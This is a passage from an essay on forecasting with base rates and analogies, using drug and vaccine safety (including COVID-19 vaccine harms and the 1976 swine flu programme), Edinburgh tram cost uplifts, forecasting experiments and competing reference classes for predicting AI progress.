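| 4.2 | 50% | 19% | 29% |
| 6.0 | 75% | 11% | 21% |

The last column shows the effect of limited follow-up. Downing and colleagues followed the medicines for a median of 11.7 years, so they would have missed most actions in, say, the fifteenth year. Missing late actions makes *p* too low and *F* too high, and both errors make a clean record look more reassuring than it is. The extra 8% is hypothetical, but late actions do happen. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study that put the chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20% over 25 years and found that only half of the new boxed warnings came in the first seven years.

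*Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* tested whether the side effects of older drugs could predict those of newer ones. The researchers chose drugs with at least four years on the market because that was the median time to a regulatory action. But half of first actions come later than the median, so four years is not a safe waiting period, and some predictions that looked like false alarms may yet prove correct.

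### Patients treated and people watching

Newer medicines have had fewer safety actions so far. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, followed 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that 130 (23%) had a safety action by the end of 2024. Their sample covers the years that Downing and colleagues studied, so if both teams counted alike, at most 59 (17%) of the 338 medicines approved after 2010 had an action, although many of these also had less time in which one could occur.

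A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require safety studies and label changes after approval. Doernberg and colleagues found that 20.7% of medicines approved before the law took effect had an action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. Among the medicines with an action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

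When harms are discovered faster, a clean record is stronger evidence that a medicine is safe. Using the newer figures, a medicine with no action after 2.5 years has about a 4% chance of one before its fifth anniversary. Under the older pattern, the chance was still about 12% after 3.1 years. However, the law may not be the reason for the faster discovery. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* notes that the researchers did not design the study to establish causes, and the law made no statistically significant difference to the overall time to first action.

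Years on the market are also a poor measure of experience if few people take the medicine. Doernberg and colleagues estimated that, among recent approvals, medicines for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach a first action (95% interval 2.4 to 28). *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* gives an average of only 4.0 years to the first serious safety event for such medicines. This is compatible with the estimate, because the average covers only the 14.5% that had an event and leaves out harms that nobody has found yet.

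More thorough surveillance can raise *p* as well as *F*, because *p* counts only harms that someone eventually finds. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied 52 cancer drugs that FDA had approved early, based on indirect signs of benefit. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. FDA may have asked for those analyses because the drugs already looked riskier, but a base rate can also be low because nobody looked carefully for harms.

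The share of drugs with safety actions also depends on which actions are counted. Mooghali and colleagues found actions for 69% of their drugs, at a median of 2.2 years, but most were additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label. Under Downing and colleagues' narrower definition, the share would be at most 23% (12 of 52).

The evidence for adjusting *p* by type of medicine is inconsistent. Downing and colleagues found almost twice the rate of safety events among biologics as among conventional drugs, but among the recent approvals that Doernberg and colleagues studied, conventional drugs reached their first action sooner than biologics.

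### A vaccine prior that hardly mattered

In late 2020, regulators had to judge COVID-19 vaccines after only a few months of large trials. They needed to know how well the vaccines worked and whether they caused rare injuries. Past cases had very different roles in answering these two questions.

Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. The companies gave the vaccine or a placebo to more than 43,000 people. Pfizer's protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, planned a Bayesian analysis of vaccine efficacy (VE), the proportion by which the vaccine reduces the risk of illness. With equal groups, the expected share of cases that occur among vaccinated people is

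$$\theta = \frac{1-\text{VE}}{2-\text{VE}}$$

θ is 1/2 for a useless vaccine and 0 for a perfect one. The prior for θ was Beta(0.700102, 1). Its mean was 0.4118, which corresponds to an efficacy of 30%, and the prior carried only as much weight as 1.7 cases of illness.

The trial then recorded 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The posterior is Beta(8.700102, 163), whose mean corresponds to an efficacy of 94.7%. The raw counts give 95.1%, and a flat prior would have given 94.5%. The prior would have needed far more weight to matter. With the same mean but the weight of 170 cases, as many as the trial recorded, it would have cut the estimate to about 70%.

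The statistician Stephen Senn (2021) worked out where the six decimal places probably came from. The companies needed an efficacy above 30%, so they appear to have centred the prior there, kept the second setting of a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, and solved for the first. Senn argued that the resulting prior didn't represent anybody's beliefs about the vaccine. He also questioned the protocol's description of it as pessimistic, since its median corresponds to an efficacy of 41%. The prior gave the vaccine a 54% chance of exceeding the 30% target before anyone had seen any results.

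Replying to Senn, Deborah Mayo quoted the statistician Ronald Fisher's objection that a prior that makes no difference might as well be left out. That is a fair criticism of this prior, which wasn't based on how earlier vaccines had performed and, with 170 cases, didn't need to be.

### Why FDA asked for two months

The same trial could provide much less information about rare harms. Its main safety group included about 19,000 vaccine recipients and had a median follow-up of two months after the second dose. The table shows the chance that a group of that many vaccine recipients would include at least one case of a harm, and uses the rule of three to estimate how many recipients would be needed for a 95% chance.

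| Rate of harm | Chance of at least one case among 18,860 recipients | Recipients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per million | 85% | 30,000 |
| 38 per million | 51% | 79,000 |
| 8 per million | 14% | 375,000 |
| 4 per million | 7% | 750,000 |

The last three rates are close to official estimates for harms that emerged later. Even one case would have been weak evidence, because it could have been a coincidence.

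FDA therefore relied on experience with earlier vaccines. Before allowing emergency use, it wanted at least half of the vaccine recipients in a trial to have two months of follow-up after their final dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), writing from inside the agency in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, explained that injuries plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. They accepted that some of the new vaccines used technologies with no history in licensed products, which was an argument for waiting longer. But they thought two months was justified by the experience with other vaccines, the urgency of the pandemic and the large benefit FDA would require.

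Other officials described the same past cases. Citeline's *US FDA's Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines* reports that Moncef Slaoui, chief scientist of the US government's vaccine programme, cited an FDA analysis in which 90% of vaccine-related injuries began within 42 days. RAPS's *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA* reports that the FDA's Peter Marks named Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, as well as inflammation of the spinal cord and of blood vessels.

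The 90% is an estimate of when injuries begin, not when anyone discovers them. A trial reveals a harm only if the harm starts during follow-up and the trial is large enough to include it. For a common harm, *F* is about 0.9, and a clean trial reduces a 10% prior probability of harm to about 1%. For a harm that affects 8 people per million, *F* is at most 0.9 × 0.14, or 0.13, and the same clean trial reduces the probability only to 8.9%.

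The set of past injuries may also over-represent early ones. Krause and Gruber took the six weeks from the US government's table of vaccine injuries, which lists conditions that are presumed, in compensation claims, to be caused by a vaccine if they start within a set period after vaccination. People more readily blame a vaccine for an illness that starts within days than for one that starts six months later, so late injuries are less likely to be listed.

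### The swine flu programme of 1976

Guillain-Barré syndrome was one of FDA's main concerns largely because of an earlier emergency. In February 1976 a recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and about 230 soldiers there caught the same virus, which resembled one found in pigs. People who had lived through the 1918 pandemic had antibodies that reacted to it, so scientists inferred that it was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

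The antibodies were good evidence that younger people lacked immunity, but poor evidence that the new virus would spread or kill as its relative had. Two viruses can be similar in the proteins that antibodies recognise and still differ in how easily they spread and how often they kill. In Bartha's terms, the shared feature was clearly connected to immunity but not to the outcome people feared.

The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, which should have lowered officials' estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Suppose they put that chance at 10% in February and thought that 80% of new pandemic viruses would have appeared elsewhere by October. With no spread by then, the formula for a clean period gives a probability of 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. The viruses that caused the 1957 and 1968 pandemics both reached several continents within months. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine,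 came to favour storing the swine flu vaccine until the virus reappeared, but vaccination began on 1 October.

Within two weeks, three elderly people died soon after vaccination at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states suspended their programmes. Judging such deaths requires a *background rate*, the rate at which an event happens anyway. Among a million people with a 4% yearly risk of death, about 770 die in an average week, vaccinated or not. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine had caused the Pittsburgh deaths.

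Guillain-Barré syndrome, however, was more common after vaccination than coincidence would explain. It normally affects one or two people per 100,000 each year, so about 90 to 170 of the roughly 45 million vaccinated Americans would have developed it within ten weeks by coincidence. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) counted 532 cases among recently vaccinated people, with the excess concentrated in the first five weeks. These figures imply nearly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. A trial with 10,000 recipients would have had less than a 10% chance of including one of these extra cases. The government stopped the vaccination programme in December.

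When another swine-origin flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, US officials watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome and found only one or two extra cases per million people vaccinated. But in 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed that children who had received Pandemrix, one of the pandemic vaccines, were developing narcolepsy, a disorder of uncontrollable sleepiness. Symptoms often began more than six weeks after vaccination. The United States had never used Pandemrix, so a class built from American vaccine injuries left out an important exception to the six-week pattern.

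### How background rates exposed the COVID-19 vaccine harms

AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines used a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells. In early 2021, European doctors began to report unusual blood clots in patients who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. These patients also had low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

The European Medicines Agency's first comparison showed that a count of all blood clots can hide a large increase in a rare kind. By mid-March about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the agency had fewer reports of blood clots of all kinds than it would have expected without the vaccine. But among people under 50, it had reports of 12 clots in the veins that drain the brain within 14 days of vaccination, when it would have expected 1.35. If the expected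 number was right, the probability of 12 or more by chance was less than one in ten million.

US officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April, 45 days after the FDA authorised it, following six similar cases among about 6.8 million doses. They later estimated a rate of about 4 cases per million doses, and about 10 per million among women in their thirties and forties. Symptoms began a median of nine days after vaccination. British regulators estimated a higher rate for AstraZeneca's vaccine, roughly 15 per million first doses.

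A 25-year-old man had developed one such clot in Johnson & Johnson's trial. The company paused the trial in October 2020, but it resumed after investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible. They had little reason to blame the vaccine, because they had only one case and no earlier reports of the condition after vaccination.

The mRNA vaccines had a different problem, *myocarditis* (inflammation of the heart muscle). By June 2021, boys aged 12 to 17 in the United States had received about 2 million second doses. CDC expected at most 4 cases in the week after those doses but had reports of 128. Citeline's *mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines To Add Warning Language On Myocarditis Risk* reports that an FDA official announced the first warning on 23 June, about six months after the agency authorised the vaccines.

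Those figures came from a system that accepts reports from anyone, so publicity could have raised the count and missed diagnoses could have lowered it. CDC also used medical records to compare recently vaccinated people with people vaccinated a few weeks earlier. Across all ages, the rate of myocarditis and related inflammation in the three weeks after vaccination was only about 1.2 times as high as in the comparison group, a difference that chance could explain. Among people aged 12 to 39, the rate in the first week was nearly ten times as high. The harm was again clear only in a narrow group, and searching many narrow groups will also produce some false alarms. The myocarditis finding was convincing because Israeli doctors had already seen the same pattern in young men soon after the second dose.

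Regulators were still revising the estimates in 2025. That April, FDA told the manufacturers to warn of 38 cases per million among males aged 16 to 25, according to ASCP's *FDA Expands Warning For Pfizer Moderna COVID 19 Vaccines* (2025), a medical society's summary of press coverage. The label changes that FDA (2025) approved in June had different figures. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, reports them as 8 cases per million doses for people aged 6 months to 64 years and 27 per million for males aged 12 to 24. ASCP's *FDA Expands Existing Warning On Two COVID-19 Vaccines* (2025) says the previous label said the problem occurred mostly at ages 12 to 17.

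These rates come from insurance claims for the 2023–2024 vaccines and include cases in the first week. They are lower than the rate of about 60 per million in the boys in 2021, but the two aren't directly comparable because those boys had received a second dose a few weeks after their first, while by 2023 most people had already had several doses or an infection.

### Which parts of the vaccine prior held

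The prior for when injuries begin was accurate. Myocarditis usually appeared within a week and the clots within about three, well under the six weeks that FDA had assumed. Waiting six months instead of two would have protected better against a late-onset harm, like narcolepsy after Pandemrix. But it would have done almost nothing to reveal the harms that did occur, because the trials would still have had too few people.

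Past cases were less helpful for predicting the kind of injury. Myocarditis was not one of Marks's examples, although doctors had seen it after smallpox vaccination. A broader FDA list from October 2020 included myocarditis, low platelets and clots in the veins as separate events to watch for, but not clots combined with low platelets. Guillain-Barré syndrome did turn out to be a risk of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and FDA added a warning in July 2021. A long list of possible injuries with known background rates was therefore more useful than a short list of the most likely ones.

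The usual delay of about four years was a poor guide to how quickly regulators would find these harms. They identified both within months because millions of people received the vaccines in that time and many officials were looking for harms. Myocarditis took longer to find than the clots, partly because older people were vaccinated first and the risk was highest in teenage boys and young men.

Early onset also does not indicate how long an injury will last. The Medical Letter reports that heart scans of patients with vaccine-related myocarditis often still showed abnormalities about five months after vaccination, and that nobody yet knows what these mean for the patients' health. Even if the trial had included several cases, two months of follow-up would have been too short to show how long the injury lasted.

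## Whether base rates and analogies improve predictions

Past cases helped regulators judge the COVID-19 vaccines, but one episode can't show whether the method works. Researchers need many forecasts made with and without comparison cases, and a record of what happened afterwards. The largest such record comes from transport, because planners build similar projects repeatedly and record each one's expected cost.

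### Uplifts for roads and railways

Flyvbjerg describes the three steps of reference class forecasting in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The planner gathers similar past projects, works out how far their costs overran, and places the new project within that distribution. In practice, the last step usually means adding a percentage, called an *uplift*, to the estimate. If *F*(*x*) is the share of past projects that overran by at most *x*, and the client accepts a chance *r* of exceeding the budget, then

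$$\text{budget} = \text{estimate} \times \left(1 + F^{-1}(1-r)\right)$$

In 2003 the British Treasury told officials to correct cost estimates for optimism. A year later the Department for Transport published the amounts to add to estimates, which Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated, and councils seeking money for transport projects had to use them.

| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
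|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

A client with many projects can use the 50% column, because savings on some will help pay for overruns on others, but a city building a single tramway needs more protection against overruns.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoters expected to spend about £320 million, a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance. Using the rail uplifts, Arup estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80% chance.

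Line 2 became part of a longer planned route from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven, and was never built in its original form. Construction began in 2008 but ran into trouble, and in 2014 the city opened only the section from the airport to York Place. The estimated cost at the time was £776 million, or about £630 million in 2004 prices. The Independent reports that a public inquiry later raised the total to £835.7 million by fully counting borrowing costs, compensation and outstanding claims.

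Even if the two schemes were comparable, Arup's 50% figure closed only about an eighth of the gap between the promoters' estimate and the final cost, and the 80% figure about a quarter. One project in five should exceed an 80% figure, so the miss alone doesn't refute the method. But £630 million is an overrun of nearly 150% on the base cost, and only one rail project in twenty had overrun by more than 80%.

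The most likely explanation is that the past cases were at a later stage. Flyvbjerg and COWI measured overruns from the decision to build, while Line 2 didn't yet have even an outline business case. Arup warned that its figures were probably too low for this reason. The Department for Transport has since commissioned new uplifts that also draw on estimates from earlier stages, and describes them in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

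The promoters then moved away from the method. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe how in 2005 the project team classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a class that consisted of three road projects in the Treasury's data. The team also cut the recommended uplift from 44% to 24%, arguing that it was managing the risks well. By 2007 it had replaced the uplift with a computer simulation based on its own list of risks, and concluded that an allowance of 15% had a 90% chance of being enough. Past rail projects had required an allowance of 68% for the same 90% chance.

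The promoters cited a handful of other light-rail schemes, none of which had overrun by more than 25%. But they measured overruns from the award of the construction contract, which comes after the decision to build and so leaves less time for costs to rise.

Applying the rail uplifts to the 2007 base estimate of £449 million gives a budget of £629 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £754 million for a 90% chance. Both figures exceed the £545 million of available funding, so the comparison would have given the council a good reason to shrink or reconsider the scheme before signing the contracts.

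The Herald reports that the inquiry criticised the promoters for failing to follow the official guidance on optimism. At that late stage, though, the guidance no longer recommended the full rail uplift, only the average result of the project's own risk analysis plus 6%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures imply that this would have added only £21 million to the allowance, and they argue that the data don't support so small an uplift. Flyvbjerg, the method's leading advocate, is here criticising rules based partly on his own work.

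Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the tram's overrun at 52%, which is high but not extreme for a rail project. They seem not to have adjusted for the section left unbuilt, since £776 million is 52% more than the £512 million budgeted in 2008 for the whole route. The city later budgeted £207 million to finish the line, bringing the total to about £980 million. That is nearly twice the 2007 estimate, although inflation accounts for part of the difference.

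The city used reference class forecasting again for the missing section. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the for York Place to Newhaven Project* began with 152 light-rail projects and kept the 89 that extended or upgraded existing lines, because entirely new lines had overrun by more. Half of the 89 had overrun by more than about 17%, and one in five by more than 57%. The project's allowance of 26% would have covered the overrun on 61% of them.

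The extension opened in June 2023, within weeks of the forecast's middle estimate of 4 July. City of Edinburgh Council's *Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery* (2024) shows that the main contractor's final account was still unsettled in April 2024. Even if the project turns out to have met its budget, that would be little evidence that the 61% forecast was accurate. Bayes' rule would favour a 90% forecast, because it gave the same result a higher probability.

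### Before and after the uplifts

A better test uses many projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and found an average cost overrun of 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects.

Much of that improvement comes from how the two groups were chosen and measured. The Treasury's sample included other kinds of public works, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which had overrun by an average of only 20.4% in Flyvbjerg's international data. Park also measured overruns against budgets that already included the uplift. A road that costs 20.4% more than its base estimate is only 4.7% over a budget with 15% added, and Park's road projects averaged exactly 4.7%. The result is therefore what one would expect if costs had followed the earlier pattern and planners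 had simply asked for more money. The budgets became more accurate, which is what the method is meant to achieve, but there is no sign that the projects became cheaper.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used simulations without reference class forecasting.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
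| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |

This comparison is more informative because planners in both countries had aimed for a stated probability. If the British budgets had a 50% chance of being enough, luck would produce a result of 62% or better about one time in ten. The American shortfall is too large to explain by luck. However, the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods, and Park left out cancelled projects, which may have included some of the worst.

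Other evaluations are mixed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that most supported the method, though many tested it on only a few projects or applied it after the fact. A study of nine American nuclear plants found that traditional estimates of dismantling costs could be better at moderate levels of confidence, while reference classes tended to be better at predicting high costs. A long-term study of a large Danish public project found no improvement and attributed this to the politics surrounding the estimates.

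A more accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have prevented some that lost money, but it would also have ruled out others whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, it would not have improved the group's economic performance.

Planners can also undermine the method by lowering their first estimate when they know someone will add 40% to it. If this happened often enough, recorded overruns would grow, and the next set of uplifts would have to rise too. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team make the initial estimate and an independent team apply the uplift.

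### Experts who list their analogies

Many decisions have no database of past cases, so forecasters have to rely on comparisons they can remember. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a more disciplined way to do this. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and asked which of several decisions the parties had made.

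Under the structured method, experts listed similar conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and noted which of the possible decisions it implied. An administrator then derived the forecast from those answers, so the experts couldn't ignore their analogies and rely on their first impression.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

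Unaided experts did little better than chance. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because experts who could recall several close cases may have known more about that kind of conflict anyway. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and asking more experts about the same eight can't show how well the method would work on others.

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) examined the danger of relying on a single comparison. They asked private-equity investors, who buy and later sell companies, to estimate the return on a current deal and then consider comparable past deals. The investors' estimates tended to be higher than the returns on those past deals, and many investors lowered their forecasts after making the comparison. This suggests that they hadn't been using what they already knew, much like Kahneman's textbook team, though their lower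 forecasts weren't necessarily more accurate.

Their second study tested a method for predicting film revenues that draws on a whole set of past cases and gives more weight to the most similar ones. Cantarelli and colleagues report that its predictions were more accurate than those of regression models. The weighting is a practical version of the partial similarity described earlier.

### An hour of training

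*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger experiment. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. Some first received less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparison classes.

The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a single yes-or-no event, this is

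$$(f-y)^2$$

where *f* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower average is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In each year of the tournament, the trained forecasters' scores were between 6% and 11% better than those of the untrained group.

That is a useful gain for so little effort, but the training covered several techniques, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes in their explanations tended to be more accurate. This could be because the classes helped them, because better forecasters use them more often, or because questions with obvious precedents are easier. To find out, researchers would need to run a trial that taught some people only about comparison classes and others only the remaining techniques.

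### Cancer specialists and the results of trials

Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, tested whether 137 cancer specialists could predict the results of trials of new treatments better than a simple average does. Each specialist estimated how likely each of five ongoing trials in their own specialty was to achieve its main goal.

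As a group, the specialists estimated the base rate fairly well. Their average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded. But their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. A rule based on the success rates of past trials did better than both.

The specialists went wrong when they tried to tell the trials apart. If 40% of trials succeed, someone who gives the specialists' own average of 34% for every trial scores

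$$0.4 \times (0.34-1)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.34^2 \approx 0.24$$

The specialists therefore made their forecasts worse by departing from that average. Their forecasts varied more from treatment to treatment than the information in them justified. Averaging the specialists' forecasts for each trial cancelled out some of the scatter and brought the score to 0.25. Shrinkage would have helped for the same reason.

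Specialists may still know something useful about new treatments. They had only a short description of each trial, and small differences between promising drugs are hard to judge. But a committee should check how often an expert's favourites have succeeded before it funds a trial because of that expert's enthusiasm.

### Why rare harms are different

All of these studies concern fairly common outcomes that researchers could check within a few years, so they provide little evidence about whether comparison classes help people estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

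Forecasts of rare harms are hard to evaluate, partly because the Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. Saying 50% when the truth is 60% adds 0.01, but saying 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 adds less than a millionth, although the forecaster has overstated the risk tenfold. Other scoring rules penalize such errors more heavily, but they still need data, and even thousands of cases may include no instance of a rare harm.

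Someone who is good at predicting elections or road costs may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging whether a new drug will injure one patient in 10,000. Their habit of looking for precedents may still help, but nobody has shown that it does.

Flyvbjerg argues in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the outside view helps most when a project is new to the people building it but uses familiar technology, such as a city's first tramway when other cities have built many. He acknowledges that good comparisons are harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and that past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. Evidence from tramways therefore more strongly supports using base rates for a slightly modified hip implant than for the first device of its kind.

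### When a causal model should replace the class

Defenders of the inside view can fairly reply that people use a class average when they can't tell the members of the class apart. Astronomers predict whether there will be an eclipse tomorrow by calculating where the Moon will be, rather than by using the share of past days that had one, and their calculations have been right many times. A causal model that has passed such tests contains information that the average leaves out, so it should replace the average.

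Cantarelli and colleagues describe research on 420 public buildings in Turkey. Reference class forecasting gave the most accurate predictions of final cost before the design stage, but once designers had produced detailed estimates, statistical models based on those estimates did better. The details of a project became more useful than its reference class once there were enough details and a record of how they related to cost.

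A causal model can also show when the class no longer applies. Suppose most tramway overruns came from moving water pipes and cables under the street. A planner laying track along a disused railway with nothing buried beneath it should expect a smaller overrun. Edinburgh's extension had part of this advantage, because workers had already moved some of the pipes during the first project. Oxford Global Project accepted that this might make the extension less risky than the 89 earlier projects, but couldn't say by how much and left the 61% unchanged. That was reasonable, since the first tram's promoters had also claimed to have reduced their risks.

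It is important that someone has tested the model on cases that weren't used to build it. Edinburgh's 2007 simulation was a causal model too, with a long list of things that might go wrong and a probability for each. But there was no evidence that allowances calculated this way, with a supposed 90% chance of being enough, had been enough nine times out of ten. American planners' simulations do have such a record, and it is poor. Budgets meant to hold 70% of the time held 53% of the time. A model's past predictions are, in effect, a reference class for judging how far to trust its next one.

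Similar past cases can supply the prior for a model's prediction, since often neither should completely replace the other. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation in which combining the two gave a smaller error than either forecast alone.

People can usually test a causal model of an unprecedented harm only in parts. Engineers can run an engine on a stand, and toxicologists can measure how quickly the liver breaks down a drug. Such tests are a good reason to move away from a base rate when the tested part caused the earlier failures. They are a weaker reason when those failures came from how the parts were put together or, as with the Titan IV, from human error.

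## Competing comparisons for artificial intelligence

People who forecast the cost of a tramway may argue over details, but they all look at other tramways. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which past cases to use. Someone who compares AI with electricity expects large changes spread over decades, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among other animals may expect a catastrophe. Much of the difference between their forecasts comes from the choice of comparison rather than from evidence about AI itself.

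### What each comparison predicts

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI among general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They reject treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people. Narayanan and Kapoor use their comparison to predict slow change, because people and organisations need time to adapt. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work to suit them.

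In November 2026 the two published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they still argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. A slow start is weak evidence that AI is comparable to electricity if a far more disruptive technology would also start slowly.

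Sceptics often compare warnings about AI with failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but they did not. Predictions of human extinction, however, would have a base rate of zero no matter how dangerous the world is, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. For smaller disasters the record is mixed. The swine flu alarm of 1976 was false, but the evidence of large tsunamis near Fukushima was sound. Past false alarms are a good reason to examine warnings about AI closely, but they don't establish the probability that these warnings are correct.

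Other forecasters compare AI with rare transitions in history. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth about 280-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. Another jump of either size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

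The most alarming precedent is the arrival of a more capable species. Many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. But humans caused all of those extinctions, so the extinctions aren't independent cases of a more intelligent species displacing others. The mammals also had no part in designing humans, whereas people train AI systems and can test them before use.

### Choosing the comparison that suits

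Hanson debated AI with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson preferred to forecast from patterns that had held across earlier economic transitions. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would be unlike any of those transitions, so forecasters had to reason about how such a system would work. He also used the evolution of human intelligence as a precedent.

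*The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 forum post, describes such disputes as "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that a convenient example belongs in the class or that an awkward one doesn't. The post objects that Hanson's series has very few data points, which may have been chosen because they fit. It also argues that historians can already explain each transition by local causes, so there is little reason to expect a common cause that would also govern AI. A commenter replied that there might be a common cause, since Hanson had suggested that recent transitions came from changes in how innovations spread.

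Even if Hanson's transitions share a cause, there are too few of them for a confident forecast, and nobody can collect more. In the earlier example of heart drugs, three past cases gave a prediction interval too wide to be useful.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people had begun to use "outside view" for many different things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't apply to these other methods. Kokotajlo added, after a comment from Yudkowsky, that a reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does. By that standard, electricity and the extinction of large mammals are analogies for AI rather than reference classes.

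One reader of the post replied that the broad distinction is still useful because looking for patterns differs from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice fits that reply if forecasters say which pattern they are using and how many cases support it.

### Counting the years without success

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to turn reference classes into a forecast for AI. It concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only that it hadn't arrived yet and how much effort had gone into AI research since the field began in 1956.

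The rule of succession, applied to 64 years without success, gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But that rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson kept the method and lowered the starting chance. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, and his prior contains one imagined success, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is

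$$\frac{m}{N-1+n+m}$$

With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 failures lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because the prior carries as much weight as 300 years of observations.

Davidson based the starting chance on four sets of past cases.

| Past cases | First-year chance they suggest |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Above 1 in 3,000; about 1 in 300 on a cautious reading and 1 in 50 on a hopeful one |
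| Ambitious technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on a stricter reading |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

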